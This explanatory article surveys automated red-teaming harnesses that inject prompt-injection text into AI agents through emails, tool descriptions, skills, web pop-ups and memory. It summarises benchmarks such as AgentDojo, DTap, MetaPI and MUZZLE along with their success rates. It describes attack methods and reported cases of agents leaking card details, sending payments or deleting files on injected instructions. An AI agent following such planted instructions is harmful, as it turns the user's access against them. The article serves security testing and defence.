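# Automated red-teaming harnesses that inject content into a running AI agent

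## What a red-teaming harness does

An AI agent is a language model that works on a user's task in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return. Red-teaming a system means attacking it with its owner's permission to find where it fails, and a red-teaming harness is software that does this to an agent automatically. The harness runs the agent on ordinary tasks and lets an attacking program, called the optimizer, write text where an outsider could have written it, such as in an email, a hotel review or a web page. It then records whether the agent does something its user never asked for. Text that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions in this way is called a prompt injection. The optimizer receives the result and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times on a single task. Researchers and AI companies use the attacks' success rates to compare models and judge defences, and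 some companies train new models on the attacks that worked.

### The agent loop

A hypothetical email assistant has a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that describe its job and list its tools: search the inbox, open a message, send a message, and add a calendar entry. The user asks it to summarize the new mail and add any meetings to the calendar. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to open a particular message. Ordinary software outside the model executes the call and appends the tool result, here the text of the message, to the conversation. The model then receives the longer conversation and produces either another tool call or a final answer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual version of this loop, known as ReAct, in which the model writes out some reasoning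 before each action and receives an observation after it.

Before every step, the software flattens the whole conversation, including the message, into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Markers in the sequence show which parts are the system prompt, the user's request and tool results. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers separate the three, since the model's architecture handles every token in the same way. Developers train models to give the user's words priority over tool results, but this produces only a tendency, and an attacker can look for wordings that make it fail.

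Databases had the same problem. A query can mix the programmer's commands with text from an untrusted user, and attackers exploited this for years through SQL injection. Parameterised queries fixed it by guaranteeing that the database engine never treats the user's text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

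*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the markers do little. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles, including user and tool, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's internal activations which markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then relabelled real users' chatbot messages as tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave this text a 76–88% probability of being user text.

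In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, using the same command each time but changing the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% where the probe rated the command least like user text to 70% where it rated the command most like user text. This fits the basic picture, in which an agent can treat a sentence in an email as a user's instruction because it sounds like one. The four probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over unchanged to the largest commercial systems.

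### Indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives through data. Greshake et al. (2023) introduced the indirect variant in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on real products, including Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, by planting text where the application was likely to retrieve it.

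Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help with a weapon. The two are easy to confuse because the attacks can be worded similarly, and Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has complained that people keep using it for jailbreaks.

The difference matters a good deal to anyone building a test. A jailbreaker controls the user's entire message and reads the reply. Someone attacking the email assistant indirectly has no chat window, does not control the user's request, and must hope that the assistant opens the right message. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces certain text, but an indirect injection usually has to cause a particular tool call with the right arguments, perhaps several steps after the agent has read it.

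Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how the injected text reaches the agent. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, attacked Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a web browser, through Reddit posts that linked to a fake shop. The agent followed the link and gave away credit card details in all 10 trials. When the researchers gave the agent the shop's address directly, the attack failed all 10 times. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and a test that pasted hostile text straight into a conversation would have missed it.

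### The five parts, and one attempt

To test the email assistant, a harness needs a target (the agent and any defence installed on it) and a simulated mailbox and calendar for the agent to work in. It also needs at least one injection point, a place in the target's inputs where the harness lets the attacker write content. Here that is the body of one message from an outside supplier; every other message in the inbox stays fixed. Run control software prepares the mailbox, starts the target and stops it. A success check decides whether the target carried out the attacker goal, the unauthorised action the injection is meant to cause. The optimizer writes the injections and improves them.

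Suppose the attacker's goal is for the assistant to forward a bank statement from the inbox to an address outside the company. One attempt goes as follows.

1. Run control restores the mailbox and calendar to a saved starting state, so that nothing is left over from the attempt before.
2. The optimizer writes an injection, for instance a text that poses as a notice from the company's own accounts department.
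3. Run control puts this text into the supplier's message and starts the target on the user's request to summarise the morning's mail and enter the meetings.
4. The target opens the messages one after another. The supplier's message comes back as a tool result like the rest, and the injection is now part of the token sequence.
5. The target either carries on with its summary or calls the send tool with the bank statement attached. The call takes effect only in the simulated mailbox.
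6. The success check looks in the sent folder for a message to the attacker's address with the statement attached. Another check looks in the calendar to see whether the user got the meetings entered.
7. The harness reports the outcome to the optimizer, which revises its text or starts on a new idea.

Steps 3 to 5 make up one rollout, a complete run of the target on one task. Each attempt requires at least one rollout, so harnesses set a query budget, which limits how many rollouts the optimizer may use.

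The calendar check in step 6 measures utility, the share of the user's own tasks that the target completes. An assistant that refused to open any mail would resist every injection in this test but would be useless. A harness that checked only the sent folder would still give it a perfect score.

What happens at step 7 depends on what the optimizer is allowed to see. Suppose the target summarised the supplier's message and warned the user that part of it looked suspicious. An optimizer that is told only that the attack failed learns very little. In *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a second model reads the record of a failed run and assigns it one of a fixed set of failure types, such as text the target ignored as data or text it flagged as out of place. If the target flagged the text, the optimizer receives an extra instruction to make its next attempt read like ordinary content. The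 red-teaming agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) works similarly. One judge inspects the state of the environment to see whether the attack worked. After a failure, another judge examines the run to find out, for example, whether the target never came across the injection or read it and rejected it.

The published harnesses differ mainly in how they divide the work. In AutoPI, a small adapter places the text, runs the target once and reads the result of the success check, while a separate engine runs the search. The engine contains no benchmark-specific code, which let Damianakis and Psounis run the same search on two quite different test suites. OpenAI's harness, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), uses an agent as the optimizer. The agent has a terminal for drafting attacks and a tool for trying them on the target. Once it submits a final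 version, the harness discards the trial runs, checks that the attack is valid, inserts it at the chosen point and resumes the target from there.

The validity check catches attacks that succeed by editing parts of a run that a real attacker could never reach. For example, someone who owns a web page can change its contents but not how the agent's search tool works or formats its results. Wallace and colleagues report that optimizers find many ways to cheat like this, so invalid attacks earn no reward during training.

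### Access, adaptation and the success rate

An attack success rate from such a harness can be interpreted only alongside the threat model, which states what the attacker can write, see and know. The threat model includes how much access the attacker has to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients and can calculate which tokens to change. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit text and see the output, as an outsider would with a model hosted on a company's own servers.

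Black-box harnesses vary in how much information the optimizer gets. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its optimizer only whether an injection succeeded. AutoPI's optimizer also gets the transcript of the run, without any hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's often gets the probabilities that the target assigned to its tokens.

Hofer and colleagues treat knowledge of the task as a separate axis. In the email example, an optimizer that knows the user will ask for a summary and calendar entries can write an injection to fit that request, but an outsider who sends a message beforehand does not know what the user will ask. Damianakis and Psounis give the optimizer the user's request and call the arrangement deliberately permissive. Ma and colleagues withhold it and score each injection by the number of different user requests on which it works. Both approaches are defensible, but their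 rates are not directly comparable because they assume attackers with different knowledge.

A static attack replays the same text against every target, while in an adaptive attack the optimizer revises the text in response to the target under test. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. In the AutoPI experiments on AgentDojo, a widely used suite of simulated agent tasks, a fixed text broke 10.4% of scenarios when the target was the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, while adaptive search broke more than 70%.

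Part of that gap comes from having more tries, since the fixed text got one attempt per scenario and the search got up to several hundred. An experiment by Wallace and colleagues helps separate the effect of extra tries from the effect of feedback. They gave an attacking model a set number of independent tries, then gave the same model an equal number of sequential tries with access to the target's responses. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of tries. The test used conversations with a blank slot in a low-priority message instead of full agent tasks, but it suggests that feedback helps beyond repetition.

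The main metric in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), which can mean the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal or the share of test cases that the attacker breaks. Suppose the harness tries the email assistant on 20 tasks with 10 attempts each, and 12 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread across 5 tasks. The ASR over attempts is 12/200, or 6%. The share of tasks on which at least one of the 10 attempts succeeded, known as ASR at 10, is 5/20, or 25%. Damianakis and Psounis report only ASR at k, where k is the stated number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues also count a test case as broken if any attack on it succeeds.

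### From fixed lists to optimizers

The first prompt injections were written by hand. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that a line of text inside a passage for translation could make the language model GPT-3 abandon the translation and print a taunt, and Willison (2022) named the technique in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The early benchmarks turned such examples into short, fixed lists of attack strings. Some scored the model on prepared inputs without running a full task. In 2024, AgentDojo put the agent in a working environment that its tool calls could change, but most results on it still came from fixed strings. Hand-written text was often enough for an attack to succeed. Li and colleagues broke commercial agents in early 2025 without an optimizer, and described automated attacks on agents as an area for future work.

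Research on image classifiers had already shown that testing with fixed attacks can miss a defence's weaknesses. Ma and colleagues recall that many defences of the 2010s reported high robustness against fixed attacks, then failed in 2018 when Athalye and colleagues adapted the attacks to them, and that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more whose designers had already tried adaptive tests. In October 2025, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did the same for language models, getting past twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, concluded that testing a defence with single fixed strings is almost useless. In 2026, DTap, AutoDojo and AutoPI all combined simulated agent environments with an optimizer. OpenAI trained its optimizer against a population of targets that were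 learning to resist it, in what it calls the largest documented training run for language-model safety. It has used successive versions of that attacker in training every production model since GPT-5.2.

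## Marking the places where content can be injected

An optimizer can write only to the places the harness exposes, so the harness's builder must first decide which parts of the agent's surroundings an outsider could reach. For the email assistant, the obvious choice was the body of one supplier's message. Deployed agents also read calendar invitations, shared documents, product reviews, the descriptions of their own tools and notes they saved days earlier. Any of these can carry an injection, but few attackers could write to all of them, and the measured success rate depends heavily on which ones the harness includes.

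### Placeholders, wrappers and injection servers

The simplest technique is to put placeholders in the data the agent may read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments: an office workspace (email, calendar and cloud drive), a Slack workspace, a bank account, and travel booking. In each one, the agent's tools read and change a shared store of data. Certain fields in that store, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file, contain a placeholder, which the harness replaces with the attacker's text before the run starts. The tools need no changes, and the agent reads the injected text along with the rest of the content when it opens the email or file.

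A test case in AgentDojo pairs a user task with an attacker goal. A short check function for each goal inspects the environment after the run, for example to see whether money has left the account. Hofer and colleagues mention a useful control, in which the suite gives the agent the attacker goal as though the user had asked for it. If an agent can't make a transfer for its own user, it won't make it for an attacker either, so a failed injection of that goal isn't evidence that the agent resisted.

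AgentDojo's test cases don't fix the wording of the injection. Invariant Labs, a company that helped build the suite, says this design draws on earlier research on adversarial attacks, in which new attacks kept appearing. The suite includes several attacks from the literature, and researchers can put others, written by hand or by an optimizer, in the same placeholders.

A badly placed placeholder can damage the task around it. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the injection replaces the bill's contents, including the payment details the agent needs. Even an agent that ignores the injection will fail the task, and the harness will record a loss of utility unrelated to how the agent handled the attack.

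*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* criticises AgentDojo for adding malicious instructions to the end of tool outputs, while Hofer and colleagues describe its injections as sitting inside realistic content. In the same example, text added to the end of the file could not have erased the bill, so Hofer and colleagues appear to be right, at least about this field.

In some user tasks, the agent encounters several placeholders. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injections and tests them on AgentDojo, puts each candidate text into every location the task selects. This makes the agent more likely to encounter the text, but it also assumes that the attacker controls all of those locations at once. That assumption is reasonable for three messages from the same sender, but less so for three files with different authors.

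Placeholders work only in environments built to contain them. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) was designed to attack agents in environments that other researchers had built to measure ordinary performance. Most of these environments share an interface with two functions. The reset function starts a new episode, and the step function takes the agent's latest action and returns what the agent observes next. DoomArena wraps both functions in an "attack gateway". The agent and the environment work as before, but the gateway can add hostile content to the environment's response before the agent receives it.

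The gateway takes its orders from a configuration with three parts:

- the attackable component, meaning the part of the loop that the attacker controls, such as the user, a product catalogue or a pop-up window;
- the attack, usually one from a library of ready-made attacks;
- the success filter, a check that decides whether the attacker got what they wanted.

To test how an agent responds to hostile product reviews, a researcher adds a few lines to the gateway so that it can write to the review field, then names that field in the configuration. Boisvert and colleagues built gateways for τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and BrowserGym, which tests agents that operate a web browser. They also list results for OSWorld, in which an agent uses a desktop computer.

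In both AgentDojo and DoomArena, a person chooses where to inject content and the attack supplies the text. In DTap, the optimizer is a red-teaming agent that chooses both. It can use four kinds of injection. Prompt injections go into the user's request, tool injections into the description of what a tool does, and environment injections into data such as emails, reviews and calendar entries. Skill injections go into skills, which are packaged sets of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them.

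To make the last kind manageable, the DTap team gave each of its more than 50 simulated environments an injection server. The server gives the optimizer functions that each write to one place an attacker could plausibly reach. The Gmail server, for example, can deliver an email. The optimizer calls these functions much as an agent calls its tools. The configured threat model determines whether the optimizer may add text before or after the existing content or rewrite the whole field.

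The optimizer can also spread an attack over several surfaces. In one of DTap's examples, the attacker uses a calendar note to tell the agent to work through a to-do list in a shared document. An email adds an item to change the user's emergency contact, and a Slack message adds another to send that contact a deposit. Each item looks harmless alone, but together they send the user's money to the attacker. The attacker must be able to write to the victim's email, Slack and calendar, and most outsiders can't post in a company's Slack.

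### Why AgentDojo has two case counts

Papers give different counts of the test cases in AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues reported 97 user tasks and 629 security cases in 2024, and *Bad Memory* (2026), a paper on agents' long-term memory, still gives 629. Other later work uses 949, and Hofer and colleagues mention more than 900 combinations.

The totals of 629 and 949 cases come from different versions of AgentDojo, which combines every user task in an environment with every attacker goal in that environment. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals for the banking environment, which makes 144 cases. The US government's modified copy of the suite, *agentdojo inspect*, added attacker goals for bulk data theft to the Workspace environment, and the original project later adopted them. The task list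 in UK Government BEIS's *AgentDojo* now shows 40 user tasks and 14 attacker goals for Workspace, or 560 cases. Eight extra goals across 40 tasks would add 320 cases, exactly the difference between the two totals.

On this arithmetic, the extra cases also raised Workspace's share of the suite from 240 of 629 cases (38%) to 560 of 949 (59%). A success rate over the whole suite now depends mostly on how an agent handles email, calendars and files, so the same agent could score differently on each version without behaving differently. *SecPO* avoids this problem by stating that it used version 1.2.1 and listing the subset of task and goal combinations that its adaptive attacks covered.

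### What a marked point assumes

When a harness marks a field as an injection point, it assumes that somebody outside the user's control could put text there. The harness cannot check this assumption. If it is false, every successful injection at that point counts as evidence of a vulnerability that no outsider could exploit.

Suppose a test of the email assistant places the injection in a supplier's message in 100 cases and in the company's own help pages in another 100. The attacks succeed in 20 of the first group and 80 of the second, for a combined success rate of 50%. If only employees can edit the help pages, the rate for an outside attacker is 20%. The 80 successful attacks through the help pages would require an employee, so they might matter a great deal to a company worried about its own staff.

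Leaving out a point has the opposite effect and is harder to notice, because it doesn't show in the results. *Bad Memory* gives an example. AgentDojo covers attacks within a single task, where the agent reads a hostile text and either obeys it or doesn't. Many agents now also save notes for later sessions. An injection that gets the agent to save a hostile instruction can affect every later session that loads that memory, long after the original text is gone.

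*Bad Memory* compares this with cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website deliver hostile code to a visitor's browser. In the reflected form, the code runs only during the visit that delivers it. In the stored form, the website saves the code and serves it to later visitors. AgentDojo tests for something like the reflected form. An agent could resist every AgentDojo injection during the task but still save one to its memory and act on it days later.

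### Success rates by surface

In DoomArena, Boisvert and colleagues show how much a small change of configuration can matter by testing a customer-service agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time when the attacker was the customer and tried to talk the agent into unauthorised compensation, but 39.1% of the time when the attacker controlled the product catalogue and tried to extract the customer's name and postcode.

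The hostile customer and the hostile catalogue differed in attack method and goal as well as injection point, so the results don't show that agents are fourteen times more vulnerable to a hostile catalogue. The customer used social engineering to get a payout, while the catalogue contained a different attack meant to get personal data. An agent might protect its employer's money carefully but readily repeat a postcode, wherever the request came from.

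The paper's results table shows two further differences between the tests. The hostile customers appeared in 50 airline tasks and the hostile catalogue in 115 retail tasks, although the caption to the comparison places both in the airline setting. Also, only the retail agent used the ReAct pattern. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the two tests gave 29.3% and 34.8%, so most of the gap disappeared. The location of the injected content may have contributed to the larger gap, but this comparison can't show by how much.

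DoomArena's web tests come closer to isolating the effect of location. On a copy of Reddit with 114 tasks, the same agents met hidden instructions in either a banner advertisement or a pop-up window, both in advertising space the attacker had bought. Banners succeeded against GPT-4o in 80.7% of tasks and pop-ups in 97.4%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, banners succeeded in 60.5% and pop-ups in 88.5%. The pop-up seems to be the more dangerous place, though it also interrupts the page, which a banner doesn't. No agent finished its user's task while the pop-up attack was running. Success also varied by site, with pop-ups succeeding against Claude in 42.7% of tasks on a copy of a shopping site, compared with 88.5% on the Reddit copy.

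DTap covers more surfaces and newer models. It ran its red-teaming agent against a substitute target, with up to ten rounds of revision per attack, and kept attacks that worked. It then replayed them against every agent in the study. For three of those agents, the success rates by surface were as follows.

| Agent framework and model | Tool descriptions | Skills | Environment data |
|---|---|---|---|
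| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 63.4% | 83.3% | 26.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4% | 27.8% | 19.7% |

Injections in skills and tool descriptions succeeded more often than injections in the environment for all three. *DTap* suggests that agents treat emails as external but tool descriptions and skills as part of their own instructions. This seems plausible, since a skill tells an agent how to do things and is of little use unless the agent trusts it.

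The size of the difference is less certain. The attacks and their goals differed between surfaces, and the researchers selected the attacks by hand after they had already worked on the substitute. The table therefore measures how well the selected attacks carried over to new targets, but doesn't measure how hard it would be to break each surface from scratch. The skill category may also contain only 18 cases, since all three of its rates are whole eighteenths (15/18, 15/18 and 5/18). If so, the gap between 27.8% and 19.7% for Claude Code could easily be chance.

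A high attack success rate for skills should also be weighed against how many people could plant one. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email, but to plant a skill or a tool description, an attacker has to publish something that the user then installs, or tamper with something already installed. An email attack that works a quarter of the time may be a bigger practical problem than a skill attack that works four times in five, depending on how freely people install other people's skills.

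DTap also separates its overall results by two kinds of attacker. In the indirect threat model, an outsider tries to exploit an innocent user's task. In the direct threat model, the user is the attacker and may combine a malicious request with injections elsewhere. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack fully reached the attacker's goal. Utility is measured in runs with no attack.

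| Agent framework | Model | Indirect ASR | Direct ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
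| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |

The *DTap* paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent under both threat models, but in its results OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against indirect attacks, which succeeded 17.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for Claude Code. GPT-OSS-120B completed only about a third of its ordinary tasks, and the researchers found that it often went along with an attack but failed to finish it, so its fairly low success rate for indirect attacks isn't a sign of good security.

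Most rows differ in both framework and model, so we can't tell from them which one caused the difference in results. The exception is GPT-5.2, which the researchers ran in two frameworks. Moving it from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw lowered the indirect rate from 46.7% to 35.6% and the direct rate from 58.8% to 38.6%, while utility fell by two points. This is decent evidence that the software around a model affects its security, but it doesn't support a general ranking of frameworks.

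Several of the authors, including the project lead, Zhaorun Chen, are affiliated with Virtue AI, which sells security products for AI systems and helped fund the work. The paper concludes that agents remain highly vulnerable and need protection beyond the model, such as external guardrails. This conclusion favors Virtue AI's commercial interests. The authors have released the platform publicly, so others can check the figures.

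### Deriving injection points from ordinary runs

Marking points by hand is slow, and it limits a security test to the environments its authors had time to build. Researchers who measure agents' ordinary abilities constantly produce new and harder environments. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) converts these environments into security tests automatically. It starts from three benchmarks: AppWorld, where a personal assistant works across nine consumer apps; VitaBench, where an agent serves customers who order food or book travel; and Terminal-Bench, where an agent works at a command line.

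MetaPI first runs the agent on an ordinary task with no attack and records everything it reads and does. A language model then works backwards from the result to find the necessary writes, which are the actions that change something and that the task requires, such as sending a payment. For each one, the model traces which information the agent needed and who wrote that information, and treats everything else the agent read as incidental.

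In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to collect money from friends who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The agent checks the user's notes and Venmo payment history, then sends the requests. The history shows that Stephen has already paid his share. It also includes a payment from William for parking, which is unrelated to the dinner. Both men wrote a free-text note with their payment, so both notes are possible injection points. Wang and colleagues call Stephen a participant, because the task relies on information he supplied, and William a bystander.

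What counts as an attack depends on whether the text comes from a bystander or a participant. A bystander has no right to influence the task, so any malicious instruction from him qualifies. A participant may influence it in some ways, so under what the paper calls the owner-authority rule, a participant's text counts as an injection only if it tries to bring about something beyond what that person may claim or decide. For example, a job applicant may call herself an AI security expert in her CV, even falsely, because applicants use CVs to describe themselves. But she may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire her, or state that the personnel department has already approved her.

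The place where content is injected has to fit the attacker's goal. If an unrelated email gets the agent to pay more than an invoice asks for, that is a prompt injection, but if the supplier raises the amount on its own invoice, an agent that pays it has done what the user asked. A harness that ignored this difference would penalize the agent for paying invoices as written. The user loses money in both cases, but a human clerk could also fall for the padded invoice, and making a model better at separating data from instructions wouldn't help.

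MetaPI proposes a place to inject text and a goal for the attack, then checks that the attacker could change the field containing the text, that the goal is harmful and that the harness can recognise success. The first check also requires the injection to leave intact the information needed for the user's task, which guards against AgentDojo's vanishing bill.

From 150 tasks, 50 in each benchmark, the process produced 183 attacks covering 107 tasks.

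| Benchmark | Tasks selected | Tasks with an attack | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 50 | 37 | 51 |
| VitaBench | 50 | 46 | 87 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50 | 24 | 45 |

The 43 remaining tasks may still be unsafe. Wang and colleagues removed 20 Terminal-Bench tasks by hand before the process began, and others dropped out because the system had no complete ordinary run, no acceptable injection point or no valid injection text. Each finished attack cost roughly 32 to 39 US cents.

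The selection depends partly on human judgements about the threat model. For each benchmark, the researchers wrote guidance about what an outsider can reach, and a language model applies it to recordings thousands of lines long. In AppWorld, the guidance excludes account balances, timestamps and passwords, which the service generates, and the user's own notes and drafts. In VitaBench, it excludes the whole conversation, because only the customer and the agent take part in it. That leaves text from merchants, such as product names and descriptions. In Terminal-Bench, an outsider may have written a log entry or a commit message, the short note that accompanies a change to code, but not the shell prompt.

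The language model also applies the owner-authority rule, and the system accepts a goal when the model can't reach a verdict on it. Some of the 183 attacks may therefore be ordinary data manipulation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying heavily on language models makes parts of the process hard to verify.

Another compromise is in how the injected text reaches the agent. MetaPI can write an injection into the underlying record, so that every later reading returns the altered text. In all the published experiments, however, it changed the tool's response on its way to the agent, and only the first time the relevant passage appeared. An agent that reread the same email would find the original without the injection. In a real attack the injection would still be there, so an agent that double-checks might behave differently.

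Across the defences the researchers tested on AppWorld, injections in information the task relied on and injections in incidental material had similar average success rates, though which did better varied from one defence to another. The researchers suggest that the extra attention the agent gives to relevant text may be offset by the owner-authority rule, which restricts what an attacker may try to achieve with that text. The type of goal made a clearer difference. Attacks that altered something the agent was already going to do, such as the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action.

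In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues apply a similar idea to web agents but pick the places by how promising they look to an attacker. MUZZLE first runs the agent on an ordinary task in a simulated web, such as replying to open issues in a code repository, and records which pages the agent visits and which parts of each page it uses. A language model then ranks those parts by how visible they are to the agent, what privileges an attacker would need to write there, and how much text they can hold. A comment box that anyone can use ranks higher than a settings page reserved for administrators.

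MUZZLE then tests its first choice before writing a real attack. A second agent, acting as an ordinary visitor to the site, posts a harmless placeholder in the chosen spot. The harness runs the original task again to find where the placeholder appears in the text the target's model receives. The optimizer uses the text around the placeholder to draft the injection. If the finished attack fails because it never reached the agent, MUZZLE moves to the next place on its list. If the agent received the injection but ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the injection and tries again in the same place.

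The attacker in this threat model can post comments, fill in forms and run a website, but can't alter a site's software or the agent. Comments and replies were the best places to inject content on all three sites where the attacks began. New forum posts worked badly because other posts soon pushed them out of sight, so the agent never read them. A harness that wrote straight into the page the agent was about to open would have overstated the danger of forum posts.

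Syros and colleagues report 44 attacks on four web applications. They ran each combination of goal, model and agent five times, and 44 matches the total number of successful runs in their results tables. The figure is therefore better understood as a count of successful runs than of separate weaknesses.

The researchers also compared MUZZLE with WASP, an earlier test suite in which people chose the injection points and wrote fixed attack texts. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's in 20%. Some of the difference may come from better injection points, such as a comment on a repository issue instead of the issue's description. But MUZZLE also adapted its texts to the target, and the researchers compared the two only on goals that MUZZLE had already achieved at least once. A fairer test of the injection points alone would use the same text at MUZZLE's points and WASP's.

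MetaPI and MUZZLE both find injection points only along routes an agent has already taken. If the target takes a different route under attack, it may never reach the marked text, and MetaPI records some of its attacks as undelivered for this reason. MetaPI searches what the tools return and MUZZLE searches web pages, so neither looks for openings in tool descriptions or skills, where DTap's attacks succeeded most often.

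## Running, interrupting and resetting the target

An injection point determines where the attacker's text appears, but the harness must also set when the attacker writes it. In the email example, the supplier's message was in the mailbox before the assistant started. A harness could instead write the message when the assistant opens it, or let the attacker reply to whatever the assistant sends. Each arrangement assumes a different attacker and requires a different degree of control over the run.

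### When the attacker writes

Many test suites fix the content before the run. AgentDojo fills its placeholders, starts the agent and doesn't intervene again. This suits an attacker who sends an email or posts a review and then waits, as most outsiders would have to. It is also easy to repeat, because the harness can save the whole starting state. But the agent may never open the message, and then the rollout is wasted because it shows nothing about how the agent responds to the text.

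A harness can also supply the content when the agent reaches the injection point. DoomArena's gateway can do this, and MetaPI does it by altering a tool's response before the agent receives it. By then the harness has access to the agent's actions so far and could pass them to the optimizer. Some real attackers have a little of this information, such as a website owner who can generate a page when the agent requests it. But someone who emailed the assistant on Monday can't tailor the message to what the assistant does on Wednesday, so if a harness shows its optimizer the conversation up to the injection point, the threat model should include that access.

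Finally, the content can respond to what the agent did earlier in the same run. The supplier might ask the assistant for an order number, receive it, and quote it in a second message to seem more trustworthy. DoomArena's hostile customer, who tries to talk a customer-service agent into paying compensation, works this way. The harness then has to run the attacker alongside the target, and a recording of one successful exchange may be useless against a target that answers differently.

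Text written in advance can still take effect in stages, without the attacker having to watch the run. In one example from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, a tampered skill contains a command that deletes the user's files, and a tampered tool description tells the agent to use that skill when it sees a certain keyword. The attack starts only when an email containing the keyword arrives.

### Pausing the agent between steps

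The simplest way to run an agent is to give it a request and wait for the final answer, but then an attack cannot intervene partway through. Prompt Siren, an open-source tool for testing prompt injection attacks and defences, gives researchers finer control. Its package page, *Prompt Injection Workbench*, attributes this control to a "state machine design". A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them in defined steps.

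A simple state machine for the email assistant could have four states:

1. The conversation is ready to send to the model.
2. The model has asked for a tool call, which hasn't run yet.
3. The tool has returned a result, which the model hasn't read yet.
4. The model has given its final answer.

The run cycles through the first three states until the model finishes. The harness advances the run one step at a time, so it can stop after the assistant opens the supplier's message but before the model reads it. An attack can then inspect the conversation and write the injection.

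If the harness can also copy the state at that moment, it can try many injections without repeating the beginning of the run. Each model call processes the entire conversation so far. Suppose the assistant's instructions and tool list take up 5,000 tokens, each step adds another 1,000, and a run needs ten calls. The calls process 5,000, 6,000 and so on up to 14,000 tokens, or 95,000 in total. If the injection arrives after the sixth call, each further attempt can start from the copy and repeat only the last four calls, which process 50,000 tokens, just over half the total.

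The drawback is that every attempt now shares the same first six steps. In another run, the assistant might open the messages in a different order or skip the supplier's message. A success rate measured from copies applies only to runs that begin the same way, so the harness should test its best injections again in complete runs.

Where the harness stops also affects what it counts as a success. DTap reports that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. The paper suggests this may happen because the agents send several tool calls in one batch without considering the consequences of each. A harness that read only the refusal would record that the agent had resisted the attack, even if a payment had already gone through.

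A recording of a finished run can replace some of these pauses. MetaPI, by Wang and colleagues, gives a language model tools to list the steps of a recorded run, read the exact text of any action or tool result, and search all the results for a pattern. If the target has a defence, the model can also look up what the defence did at a given step and check how it would treat new text. These tools help the model choose a promising attack before running the agent again, but only a new rollout can show how the agent would respond to it.

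### Repeated attempts on a target with no memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios. In one, the target decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, the target drafts answers to support tickets, and the attacker controls one of the tickets. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, with five battles for every scenario and attacker-target pairing, or 945 in total. Each battle ended at the attacker's first success or after 15 rounds.

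The target starts each round in a fresh session with no memory of earlier rounds, so "multi-turn" in the paper's title doesn't mean one continuous conversation. The attacker keeps its earlier texts, the target's replies and the feedback from the success check. This reasonably models someone who can open a new chat after every failure.

The table shows the share of battles that the attacker had won by the end of each round.

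| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
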